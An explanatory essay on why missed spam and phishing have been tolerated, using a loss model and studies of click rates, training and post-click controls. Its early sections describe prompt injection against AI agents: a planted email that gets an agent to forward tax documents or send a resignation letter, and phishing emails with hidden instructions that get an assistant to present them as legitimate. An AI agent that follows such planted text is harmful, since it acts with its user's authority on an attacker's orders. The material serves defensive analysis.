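# Why missed spam and phishing are tolerated, and what changes when an AI agent takes the harmful step

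## The claim that filter misses are tolerable because a person must still act

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, a supplier or a colleague and asks the recipient to open a file, follow a link, type a password or pay a bill. Spam is the wider category of unsolicited bulk mail, most of it only annoying. Mail providers and employers filter both, but every filter lets some bad mail through. Most people tolerate this. A phishing email usually does no harm until the reader acts on it, and most readers don't.

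AI agents have put the tolerance of missed spam and phishing in doubt. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read content and act for a user. It may read the user's inbox and also be able to send mail, make payments or delete files. Security specialists and journalists now disagree about whether attacks on agents are another form of phishing, for which imperfect defences are tolerable, or a different problem to which that tolerance doesn't extend.

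### One missed email

For 16 days in May 2026, Virus Bulletin, an organisation that tests security products, ran mail filters against a live stream of spam and legitimate mail. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes one phishing email from the test, with the subject "Emailing: Customer PO". Its short, businesslike text asked the recipient to process a purchase order, with a Word file attached. The sender's address belonged to a real business account on Microsoft 365 that an attacker had probably taken over. Because the email did come from the domain it claimed, it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks of a sender's domain. Microsoft's system gave it a low spam score. The Word file contained a link labelled as the purchase order, but no macros, the small embedded programs that scanners look for. The link led to a phishing page on a web address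 unrelated to the sender.

Suppose this message reaches somebody in an accounts department. The filter has delivered a malicious message as if it were harmless, which is called a filter miss. A filter's miss rate is the share of malicious messages it delivers this way. The company has not lost anything yet, because the recipient still has to open the attachment, click the link and follow the instructions on the linked page before the attacker gains anything. The human step is the click, payment, password entry or reply without which a missed message does no harm.

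Misses of this kind are rare with good products. About 11,000 of the spam messages in the test linked to a phishing or malware site. The best filter caught 99.99% of them, missing roughly one. Zoho Mail, which also earned a certificate, missed 53, and the open-source filter Rspamd missed 4,973, close to half. These figures are of little use for judging how filters handle the most dangerous mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam for end-users*, the test leaves out spear phishing (messages written for one particular victim) and fake requests from the chief executive. Vendors also pay for most of the tests.

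### What a filter decides

A filter estimates how likely a message is to be bad and blocks it if the estimate exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter miss less bad mail but block more good mail, until it misses no bad mail because it blocks everything.

In 2000 Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues worked out the threshold for blocking a message in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. Let p be the probability that a message is spam, and suppose that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message pass. Delivering the message then has an expected loss of p, and blocking it has an expected loss of λ(1 − p). Blocking has the lower expected loss when p/(1 − p) > λ, or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ).

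The blocking threshold depends on λ, which depends on what happens to blocked mail. If the filter deletes it unseen, a λ of 999 is reasonable, and the filter should block only messages with an estimated spam probability above 99.9%. If the filter returns the message with a request to resend it to a private address, wrongly blocking a legitimate message does less damage. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used a λ of 9 for this case, which gives a threshold of 90%. They used a λ of 1, with a threshold of 50%, for a recipient who does not care about the sender's extra trouble.

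They tested these settings on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With λ at 1, their best filter caught 83% of the spam, and about one in 200 of the messages it blocked was legitimate. With λ at 999, the best filter blocked no legitimate mail but caught only about 63% of the spam, letting more than a third through. They thought even this filter was unsafe to use, because with λ at 999 one wrongly blocked message counts for more than missing all 481 spam messages.

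Filters have improved enormously since then, but the preference has stayed. Virus Bulletin scores a product by its spam catch rate minus five times its rate of wrongly blocked mail. Given the mix of mail in the May test, one lost legitimate message lowered a product's score as much as about 400 missed spam messages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the same trade-off for operators in *Phishing attacks*, its guidance for organisations. Sending every suspicious message to a junk folder leaves users with a lot of mail in which they may still click on something bad, while blocking every suspicious message loses some genuine ones. The NCSC advises operators to keep adjusting the rules towards the "best compromise" and to plan for the phishing that will always get through. Vendors also plan for misses. Microsoft (2026) reports its misses per 1,000 users and calls the removal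 of malicious mail after delivery a "critical backstop".

Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated the harm of a miss as the work of deleting one message by hand. A few years later Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, wrote that a miss "simply causes slight irritation", whereas a wrongly blocked message can be critical. Yet Fawcett also describes the "Nigerian money" scam, in which victims gave a stranger access to a bank account and the stranger emptied it. That loss is more than a slight irritation, so these low estimates make sense only if one attributes the loss to the victim's decision to reply and counts the filter's error as only showing the victim an unwanted message.

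For phishing, a more accurate cost for a miss would be the probability that the recipient complies multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a legitimate message costs £10 on average, that complying with a phishing message costs £1,000, and that one recipient in a thousand complies. A miss then costs £1 on average, λ is 10, and the filter should block any message it considers more than 91% likely to be phishing. If one recipient in ten complies instead, a miss costs £100, λ falls to 0.1, and the threshold drops to 9%. With the same filter and equally skilled attackers, the operator must now either discard a good deal of legitimate mail or accept much larger losses, because of a change in who reads the mail and what the reader does with it.

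### The claim as an argument

Laid out in steps, the case for tolerating misses runs as follows:

1. Filters miss some malicious messages, and no acceptable setting brings the number to zero.
2. A missed message does harm only if someone acts on it.
3. Most people who receive such a message do not act on it.
4. Therefore a small miss rate is acceptable.

Hardly anyone disputes that filters miss some harmful messages. Ordinary mail nearly always requires a person to act before it does harm; the known exceptions are attacks on flaws in the software that processes a message, which can succeed before anyone clicks. Most people do not act on the messages that get through, but the share who do can be large. The NCSC describes a financial company with about 4,000 employees that received 1,800 emails carrying malware in a single campaign. The filter stopped 1,750, and staff clicked on 14 of the 50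 that reached an inbox. A company that relied on its employees' judgement alone would have been in trouble. Filter misses are therefore tolerable only if they are rare, readers are somewhat reluctant to act, and the loss from each successful attack is limited.

The argument is also silent about who "someone" is. For most of the history of email there was no reason to ask.

### How the comparison entered the debate

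The comparison between attacks on agents and fraud against people predates the dispute over it. Its best-known statement is in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post of 22 December 2025 about the company's web browser. In Atlas's agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types as the user would. The post deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something its user did not ask for by placing text in content the agent reads.

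OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker sends an email with instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The user asks the agent to summarise the unread mail. The agent reads the attacker's message along with the others, and if it follows the instructions, it sends the documents to that address. Unlike in the purchase order example, the user has clicked on nothing and may never have seen the email. The user made a sensible request, and the agent performed the consequential action, meaning the action that itself causes the loss, such as sending data, moving money or running code. In testing, OpenAI's own system found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter in the user's name.

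OpenAI wrote in the post that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Social engineering uses deception and persuasion, rather than a software flaw, to get someone to act. The company's explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering that tries to trick AIs just as phishing tries to trick people.

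Taken literally, the sentence in the December post is a prediction that prompt injection will remain a problem. That is fairly safe, since in June 2026 Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, still called it an "unresolved problem". This does not mean the losses will be bearable, and OpenAI did not claim they would be regardless of what users do. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid broad orders, such as telling it to review their mail and take whatever action is needed. It also advised them to check carefully when the agent asks them to confirm a purchase or an email, which restores a human step that the agent had removed.

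The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and phishing a misleading excuse. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw: language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from an attacker's. Users can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can repair the model. According to the article, equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do and still use the internet.

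The Decoder is surely right about the repair. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction, the user can't fix the model by being more careful, but OpenAI can retrain it, and had just done so. The contrast with trainable humans, however, is much weaker than it looks. According to the NCSC, no training can teach people to spot every phishing attempt, and people click for reasons, such as being busy or stressed, that threats of punishment do not change. People still fall for phishing despite training, so the success of training can't explain why we tolerate it. The harm from a miss also depends on how often the attack succeeds and how much the deceived party is able to do, not only on whether the weakness is technical or human.

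Eric Lawrence had raised a more practical doubt three months before OpenAI's post. He works on SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that stops people from opening websites known to be dangerous, though on his blog he speaks only for himself. In *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), he addressed a question he is often asked, whether SmartScreen could keep agents away from bad sites as it does human users. He wrote that it should and does, but that this is "wildly insufficient". New bad sites appear every second, and a service that looks for phishing pages, malware and technical-support scams would very probably not recognise a page whose only harmful content is a paragraph addressed to an AI.

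Lawrence was no more hopeful about the opposite policy of allowing only good sites, because no list of trustworthy sites exists. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host the threats it was built for, and many reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets written by strangers. Attackers also use reputable services to reach people. One lure in Virus Bulletin's test arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used system for tracking work requests. But a person who believes that notification must still leave Jira for the attacker's page, where a blocklist has another chance to stop the attack. A stranger's text on a reputable site can be enough to attack an agent. Lawrence calls an agent that obeys such text a confused deputy, a program that uses its user's authority on somebody else's orders.

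Attackers have since combined phishing and prompt injection in the same email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports research that Barracuda, an email security company, published on 7 October 2026. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the text, and hidden instructions that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the research is evidence that attackers are trying this, but offers little evidence of how often it works.

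If an assistant can only summarise messages, a person must still act, though they now do so on the advice of a program they trust. If the same assistant can also send mail or make payments, an attacker may no longer need the person at all. The filter has made the same mistake in both cases, which raises the question of which part of the claim depends on the actor being a person.

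## From delivered message to loss: how the probabilities multiply

Whether people can go on tolerating filter misses when an agent reads the mail depends on how a delivered message turns into a loss. The loss one should expect over some period, say a month, is a product of five numbers:

L = N × m × h × d × v

- N is the number of malicious messages that attackers send.
- m is the filter's miss rate.
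- h is the chance that the recipient of a missed message acts on it.
- d is the chance that the later controls fail once the recipient has acted. Later controls are safeguards that can still prevent or undo the loss at that point, such as a second login check or a bank that recalls a transfer.
- v is the average loss from an attack that has got past all of this.

N × m is the number of filter misses, and h × d × v is the average loss per miss. Replacing the reader with an agent changes h and may change d, but m stays the same if the filter does.

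### Why the steps need not be independent

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. h covers only the messages that the filter missed, and d covers only those that the filter missed and the recipient acted on. With these definitions the multiplication is just the chain rule of probability:

P(missed, acted on, not stopped) = P(missed) × P(acted on | missed) × P(not stopped | missed, acted on)

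The rule holds even when one step depends closely on another, as is often the case in practice. A well-written message from a hijacked business account is harder for both the filter and the recipient to detect. A phishing page too new to be on the filter's list of bad links is probably too new to be on the browser's list as well.

Dependence does cause errors when someone estimates h from the wrong messages. Suppose attackers send 90,000 crude messages and 10,000 careful ones. The filter misses 0.1% of the crude messages and 5% of the careful ones, and recipients would act on 0.1% of the crude messages and 5% of the careful ones they receive. Then 90 crude and 500 careful messages arrive, and recipients act on about 25 of them, so h is about 4.3%. Measuring h on a representative sample of everything the attackers sent would give 0.59% and predict three or four acts, roughly a seventh of the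 true number. A filter that is good at catching crude mail makes this underestimate worse, because it removes messages that people would have ignored.

### Which act to count

We also have to decide which act h refers to. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, sorted 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 by what each asked the recipient to do. Of these, 73.0% asked the recipient to visit a link, 13.6% to phone or use a messaging service such as WhatsApp, 3.0% to reply by email, and 1.2% to open an attachment.

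After clicking a link, the reader usually still has to type a password or a card number. A browser warning that appears between these steps is counted in d if h is the chance of a click, but in h if h is the chance of typing the password. Either definition works as long as the warning is counted only once. A mail provider that deletes a malicious message from the inbox before anyone reads it also lowers h, because nobody has acted yet.

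The action an email requests also determines which later controls can work. Park and colleagues calculate that 18.2% of the emails request only actions other than visiting a link, so no defence that checks links can catch them. Among emails about a supposed invoice, 59% direct the recipient to a phone number or messaging service, typically to dispute a charge, and a browser can't warn recipients about a phone call.

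Losses are partly visible for one small group of emails, those that ask only for a cryptocurrency payment. Park and colleagues found 2,539 wallet addresses in these emails. Public records showed that 215 of the wallets had received money, for a total of $414,979, or about $1,900 each. The true total may be higher because Monero payments are not publicly visible. These figures don't give a value for h because nobody outside the gangs knows how many copies of each email they sent, and a wallet may also collect money from other frauds.

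### A spam operation measured from the inside

Outsiders can rarely measure the whole chain, because only the sender knows N and only the sender's website records who responded. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured it by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders.

Storm's master servers passed orders through relay machines to the worker machines that sent the mail. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which then served as relays. As orders came through, the researchers' software replaced the spammers' links with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Apart from the links, the workers sent the same spam to the same people as they would have anyway.

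One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The copied site let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error at checkout, so the researchers counted attempted purchases and could not tell how many would have gone through. Two other campaigns spread Storm's own malware, disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers instead offered a harmless program that signaled them when someone ran it. They also excluded visits from automated crawlers, which made most of the requests to the sites.

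The counts from Kanich and colleagues, with the ratios between them, are as follows:

| | Pharmacy | Postcard malware | April Fool malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages attempted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Site visits | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
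| Accepted, as a share of attempted | 23.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Visits per accepted message | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Final acts per visit | 1 in 376 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 |
| Final acts per attempted message | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 265,000 | 1 in 178,000 |

Visitors to the malware site were about 31 times as likely to run the program as pharmacy visitors were to try to buy something. The average pharmacy order was close to $100, while the postcard software was free and seemed to come from a friend. So h can vary greatly with what the message asks for, even when the same network sends the mail.

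The study has no overall figure for m, because a mail server can accept a message and still put it in the junk folder, and Kanich and colleagues didn't know which filters the recipients used. In their test accounts, Gmail put 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, Hotmail put none there, and a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let 0.131% through. If every recipient had had Gmail's filter, only about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of them would have had to draw a click to produce the 10,522 visits. That is hard to believe, so most of the visitors probably had weak filters or none, or looked in their junk folders. The researchers did find many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence against spam. A single average miss rate would therefore have described very few of the mailboxes Storm sent spam to.

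The 28 attempted purchases came to $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million messages attempted. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, so a pharmacy that paid that rate would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, and estimated that the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million a year from it. One purchase per 12.4 million messages can evidently support a business if messages are cheap enough, so a tiny h doesn't stop attackers from sending more.

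These figures date from March and April 2008 and measure spam sales and attempted infections, not phishing losses. Kanich and colleagues "caution strongly" against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions in any other context.

### Phishing, from the fake page to the fraud

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, came closer to measuring phishing losses, but followed only the later part of the chain. They worked with a large financial services company that phishers often impersonate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, or send the victim there afterwards, which leaves a record in the company's logs. For the year to September 2019, the researchers matched some of these records to customers' accounts, using identifiers from the customers' earlier visits to the genuine site.

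At least 7.42% of the identifiable customers in the study later suffered a fraudulent transaction. If h is the chance of a click, this figure is an estimate of d, but only for one company and only for phishing pages that left traces in its logs. Those pages made up about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company. The data start when somebody visits a page, so they don't show how many messages the attackers sent or how many the filters missed.

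Oest and colleagues also found that d depends heavily on when the victim clicks. An average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it nearly nine hours in, after about 63% of the victims had arrived. Browser warnings then cut the attack's effectiveness by more than half within two hours of detection, and by at least 90% within seven. The browser therefore gave almost no protection to people who clicked in the first hour, but people who clicked the next day were fairly safe.

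Late controls are useful partly because people are slow to click. In the Storm study, only about 10% of the pharmacy's visitors clicked straight away, and another 10% took between a week and a month.

### One health system's monthly mail

HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, which has some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, according to HealthTech, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through.

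The figure of 15,000 malicious messages in employees' inboxes is an illustration, not a count. It fits the formula if all 15 million blocked messages were malicious and the filter blocked 99.9% of malicious mail, which makes N just over 15 million and m 0.1%. The number of missed phishing messages would be smaller if much of the blocked mail was ordinary spam, as it presumably was, and larger if the filter caught less than 99.9% of phishing.

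Assume that recipients act on 1.4% of the missed messages. This is a click rate, so it overstates the share who would go on to type a password or pay. About 210 people would then act each month (counting each act as a different person), or seven a day. What this costs depends on the later controls. With an invented loss of $1,000 per successful attack, the monthly figures are:

| Chance that later controls fail (d) | Successful attacks | Expected loss (L) |
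|---|---|---|
| 100% | 210 | $210,000 |
| 50% | 105 | $105,000 |
| 10% | 21 | $21,000 |
| 1% | 2.1 | $2,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | $210 |

L is proportional to d, as it is to every other factor. Cutting d from 10% to 1% reduces L as much as improving the filter from 99.9% to 99.99%, without putting any more legitimate mail at risk. If h rose from 1.4% to 14%, because staff became careless or because an AI agent that complied more readily was reading their mail, the increase would cancel the tenfold reduction in d.

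Good measurements of d are scarce. One comes from the FBI team that tries to freeze stolen money before the thieves can withdraw it. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%. This control therefore failed for about 42% of the money. That figure excludes thefts that nobody reported in time, which would raise d, and thefts that a bank stopped on its own, which would lower it.

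### What the average hides

A flat $1,000 per success is the least realistic number in the hospital example. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public about internet crime, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing with total losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. It also lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account, usually to divert a payment. Those losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, which is more than a hundred times the average for phishing and spoofing. Both averages are only rough guides to v, because a complaint is not the same as a successful attack.

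The average loss across both categories is about $15,000 per complaint, which is far from the average for either one. Business email compromise accounts for 11% of the combined complaints and 93% of the losses, but probably a much smaller share of the mail. Park and colleagues classed only 0.2% of their phishing emails as internal business messages, the theme they connect with this kind of fraud, although some of the fake invoices may belong there too.

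In the hospital example, setting d at 10% gives 21 successful attacks a month. Suppose 20 of them cost $1,127 each, the FBI's average for phishing, and one reaches a finance officer and costs $123,005. HealthTech describes a message that might cause such a loss, an email from a business partner's compromised account asking for banking details for an invoice. The month's loss is $145,545, and the finance officer's mistake accounts for about 85% of it. The other 14,979 missed messages cost nothing. The average miss therefore costs $9.70, even though nearly everyone who looks at a miss will see a harmless one.

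This makes experience a poor guide to the risk. Suppose one miss in 100,000 leads to a loss of $123,000, and misses are independent. An organisation with 15,000 misses a month has about a 41% chance of going six months without such a loss. After such a period, its staff could reasonably conclude that missed phishing is a nuisance, even though the expected cost over those six months was about $110,000.

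The right blocking threshold depends on the cost of a miss, so it differs between recipients. Suppose that losing a legitimate message costs $10, h is 1.4% and d is 10%. The filter should then block a message to an employee whose mistakes cost $1,127 only if it is more than 86% likely to be malicious, but it should block a message to the finance officer if that likelihood is above about 5%. Few finance departments could work with a filter that strict, so they have to accept some misses and reduce h, d or v instead.

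## What people and later controls stop after a filter miss

A person who opens a message the filter missed usually has information that the filter lacks. The clerk who receives the "Customer PO" email can look up whether the company has such a customer, may remember that this customer always orders through a website, and can ring the customer on a number from an old invoice. None of this requires spotting a forged address, and the address on that email was genuine. Most of the evidence on how often people use such information comes from employers who send their own staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks.

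### How often people click

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, collects results from 8,395 of these email campaigns. In the median campaign, 1.4% of recipients clicked. The median was closer to 2% for campaigns by phone call or text message, though Verizon had only 35 of them and cautions that the sample is small. A higher rate is plausible, at least for calls, because a caller, unlike the sender of a mass email, can answer the victim's objections.

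Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found much higher rates at UC San Diego Health, the health system whose monthly mail HealthTech described. In each of eight months in 2023 the health system sent its staff, 19,789 people in all, a fake phishing email. It used ten different emails and sent them in different orders to randomly chosen groups. The share of recipients who clicked varied enormously with the subject:

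| Subject of the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.82% |
| Account login | 1.85% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.62% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% |
| OneDrive document (medical) | 9.20% |
| DocuSign document | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation | 10.33% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.60% |
| Dress code | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | 30.80% |

Weighted by the number of recipients, these rates average 12.7%, about nine times Verizon's median. Some of the gap probably comes from how the rates were calculated. Ho and colleagues left out inactive accounts, whose owners can't click on anything, and a few very successful emails raise an average more than a median. The choice of email also matters a great deal. The two emails about a password or a login had rates close to 1.4%, and a set of campaigns made up mostly of such emails would have a similar median.

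Knowing what to expect helps people spot phishing messages that seem out of place, but it also makes them more likely to believe messages that fit. An employee whose account works has reason to doubt an email saying there is a problem with it, and most people have heard of this kind of phishing. The same employee has little reason to doubt an email about a new vacation policy, since employers do change these policies, and would want to know the details. An attacker who has taken over a business account and read its mail is well placed to write messages that match what recipients expect.

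Neither study measures exactly h in the loss formula, the chance that the recipient of a missed message acts on it. The health system set its mail system to let the fake emails through, so the trial doesn't show how people treat messages that would have got past the filter unaided. The trial also counted clicks, and someone who clicks may still close the page without entering a password, so fewer people would have lost anything than clicked.

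In the first month 9.7% of the employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Some employees were more prone to clicking than others. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, roughly 65% would have clicked at least once and about 5% three times or more, but the actual figures were 56% and 9.8%. Still, more than four in five of the people who clicked did so only once or twice, so removing the most frequent clickers would have left most of the clickers in place.

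Attackers have also tried to improve their chances by having language models write for them. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught on its platform. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques these users sought help with. Yet phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches, the same as the year before, and Verizon suspects that more fluent text isn't enough to fool more employees. That steady share is weak evidence about click rates. Phishing's share of breaches can stay level while clicks rise if other attacks also become more successful, and Verizon's data leave out fraud against private individuals.

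### How little training changes

Employers train people to click less often. In the UC San Diego trial, four randomly chosen groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a fake email, while a fifth saw only an ordinary error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. About 1% of the trained groups clicked on the login email, compared with 3.4% of the untrained group. Training made no clear difference for the vacation email, which 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups and 31.0% of the untrained group clicked on. An attacker who switches from the login email to the vacation email therefore gains far more clicks than this training prevents.

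The employees also had to take an online security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked. Those who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue.

The training may fail partly because so few people absorb it. Only staff who click see the training page, about a tenth of them in a typical month. More than half of visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw it completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email. But people who choose to finish may be more careful to begin with, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether the rest would benefit if they were required to finish.

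Many earlier studies reported that training works. According to Ho and colleagues, most took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison, so a fall in clicks could mean that the later emails were less convincing. The other large trial, by Lain and colleagues, supports their findings. It followed 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up by the same group, training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned of the consequences of failing again. This suggests that people benefit mainly from the reminder that phishing exists.

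An organisation can therefore rely on most staff to ignore most phishing, but it has no cheap way to make them much better at it. To reduce losses, it will usually do better to work on what happens before and after someone decides whether to click.

### Time to find out

A missed message may sit in an inbox for hours before anyone opens it, and in that time somebody else may discover that it is malicious.

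DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a security company's summary of an earlier Verizon edition, gives a median of 49 seconds for users to fall for a phishing email. The clock presumably starts when the user opens the message, which would mean that people who fall for phishing hardly deliberate. The useful delay comes from people opening their mail at different times.

Suppose 100 employees receive the vacation email and open it at times spread evenly over an eight-hour day. If nobody removes it, about 31 of them will click. But if an early reader reports it after half an hour, and the security team removes it from every inbox half an hour later, only 12 or 13 people will have opened it and about four will have clicked. Removing the email cuts clicks by seven-eighths without any improvement in employees' judgment. If an AI agent opened all 100 copies on arrival, the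 report would come too late to prevent any of them from being opened.

Microsoft calls its automatic version of this removal zero-hour auto purge. When Microsoft learns that a message it has already delivered is malicious, the service moves it from the inbox to junk or quarantine. This can't undo a click, so it protects only people who haven't yet acted on the message.

Even late in an attack, there are usually some phishing emails that recipients have not yet acted on. In their study of phishing pages that imitated a financial company, Oest and colleagues compared when attackers sent emails with when victims arrived. Soon after anti-phishing services detected a page, victims arrived more slowly. A day later, visits were again growing faster than the number of emails sent. Oest and colleagues infer that people were following links in old emails. Deleting those emails would have stopped the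 late visits even while the page was still online.

Training may also improve reporting more than it reduces clicking. DomainTools (2025), summarising Verizon's 2025 report, writes that training people to report phishing seems to have a positive effect, although the click rate remains a concern. Reports help most when a message reaches many people. If an attacker writes to only one finance officer, no colleague can raise the alarm first.

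Attackers try to delay detection. Many phishing pages use cloaking, showing a harmless page or an error to any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler. On average, the attackers appear to have tested a page about an hour before the first victim arrived. The study's averages also make the defenses look better than they were, because the largest 10% of the attacks drew 89% of the victims, and some campaigns stayed online for as long as nine months on a single hacked domain. *7 Days Later* (2025) points out that all of the phishing in the study imitated PayPal, so the figures may not hold for other targets. Phishing sites in general seem to last anywhere from hours to several weeks.

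After a victim types a password, there is a further delay before the thief uses it. Among PayPal customers who were defrauded, the fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.19 days after the visit to the phishing page. Some came within an hour, and about 4% came more than two weeks later. A victim who becomes suspicious that evening can often still change the password in time. The company could also see in its logs which customers had visited a phishing page, and secure their accounts before the thieves used them. Oest and colleagues report that their system protected tens of thousands of accounts this way.

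This wait doesn't exist when a person makes a bank transfer to the thief, because the money is lost as soon as it is transferred, unless somebody gets it back.

### Controls after the click and after the password

Which later controls can help depends on how far the victim has gone:

| Control | When it acts | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser warning | After the click, before the page appears | Pages too new for the list, cloaking, phone calls |
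| Passkey | After the click, when the victim tries to log in | Sites that still accept a password, victims who are already logged in |
| Second login factor | After the victim enters the password | Pages that pass on the code at once, repeated login requests |
| Locking the account or changing the password | After the thief has the password | Thieves who act quickly |
| Bank check or recall | After the victim orders a payment | Victims who insist, money that the thief has already withdrawn |

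Browser warnings protect only people whose browsers show them. In the PayPal study, 81% of the identifiable visitors to the phishing pages used Chrome, Safari or Firefox, which use Google's list of dangerous sites. Another 8% used Samsung's browser, which Oest and colleagues believed had no phishing detection in 2018 and 2019. Most of the visitors were on phones, where it is harder to see the full web address and spot a problem with it.

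If the victim does type a password, a second login factor, such as a code the real website sends to the customer's phone, can stop a thief who has only the password from logging in. But according to Oest and colleagues, some phishing kits (ready-made packages for setting up a fake site) can intercept text-message codes in real time. The victim types the code into the fake page, and the attacker uses it on the real site before it expires.

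Other systems ask the user to approve each login by tapping a button on a phone. An attacker with the password can then try to log in over and over, until the user taps the button to make the requests stop. DomainTools reports that this tactic appeared in 14% of the social engineering incidents in the 2025 edition of Verizon's report. This type of second factor still depends on a human decision.

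With passkeys, users don't have to judge whether a login page is genuine. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device, and the device will use it only with the website it was created for. Even a user who is fooled by an imitation of that website can't use the passkey there. Unlike a browser warning, this protection works even if nobody has detected the attack. But it covers only logging in, and if the real site also accepts a password, the attacker can still ask for that.

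These controls work only if they are switched on. In one dataset that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without a second factor on the cloud services that run their computers. A stolen password may be all an attacker needs to get into such an account. In another dataset, which covered outside suppliers' cloud accounts, organisations fixed half of their second-factor problems within about a month, but about a third of the problems lingered.

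Verizon also describes a fraud that avoids most of the controls in the table. The attackers flood an employee's inbox with suspicious messages by signing the employee up for many mailing lists. Then someone claiming to be from the IT help desk contacts the employee on Microsoft Teams, offers to fix the problem, and asks for access to the employee's screen. The employee grants it through a remote-support tool that the company has approved. There is no fake page for the browser to block, and the employee is already logged in, so no passkey or second factor is needed. The spam is the harmless type that people delete without a thought, but the attackers use it to make their offer of help believable.

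Verizon calls this pretexting, to distinguish it from phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits. Training people to check an email's sender and wording does little to prepare them for a live conversation. Firm rules work better because employees don't have to judge whether the person on the line sounds honest. For example, a company can require that the help desk never make first contact through an outside account, or that nobody reset a password without checking the caller's identity in a set way.

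One rule for payments is that a second employee must confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. British banks also compare the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. After the money has gone, a card company may reverse a card payment, but a bank transfer is harder to recover, even with help from the FBI team that works to freeze fraudulent transfers.

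### A human element in 62% of breaches

The evidence that people ignore most phishing seems to conflict with another Verizon finding. In 62% of the more than 22,000 breaches in the 2026 edition, people unintentionally helped the attacker succeed or caused the breach by mistake. Verizon considers the increase from 60% the previous year too small to deserve much analysis. It advises readers to plan for the fact that "people are not computers." A sceptic could fairly ask why anyone should rely on a human step when people contribute to most breaches.

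The 62% includes much more than people who fall for messages. According to DomainTools, 32% of breaches in the 2025 edition involved abuse of login details, 23% deception of people, 14% errors, and 7% people running malicious software, with some overlap. An employee who accidentally publishes a customer list counts towards the total, although no attacker sent them anything. In the 2026 edition, phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches and pretexting in 6%, compared with 31% for software flaws.

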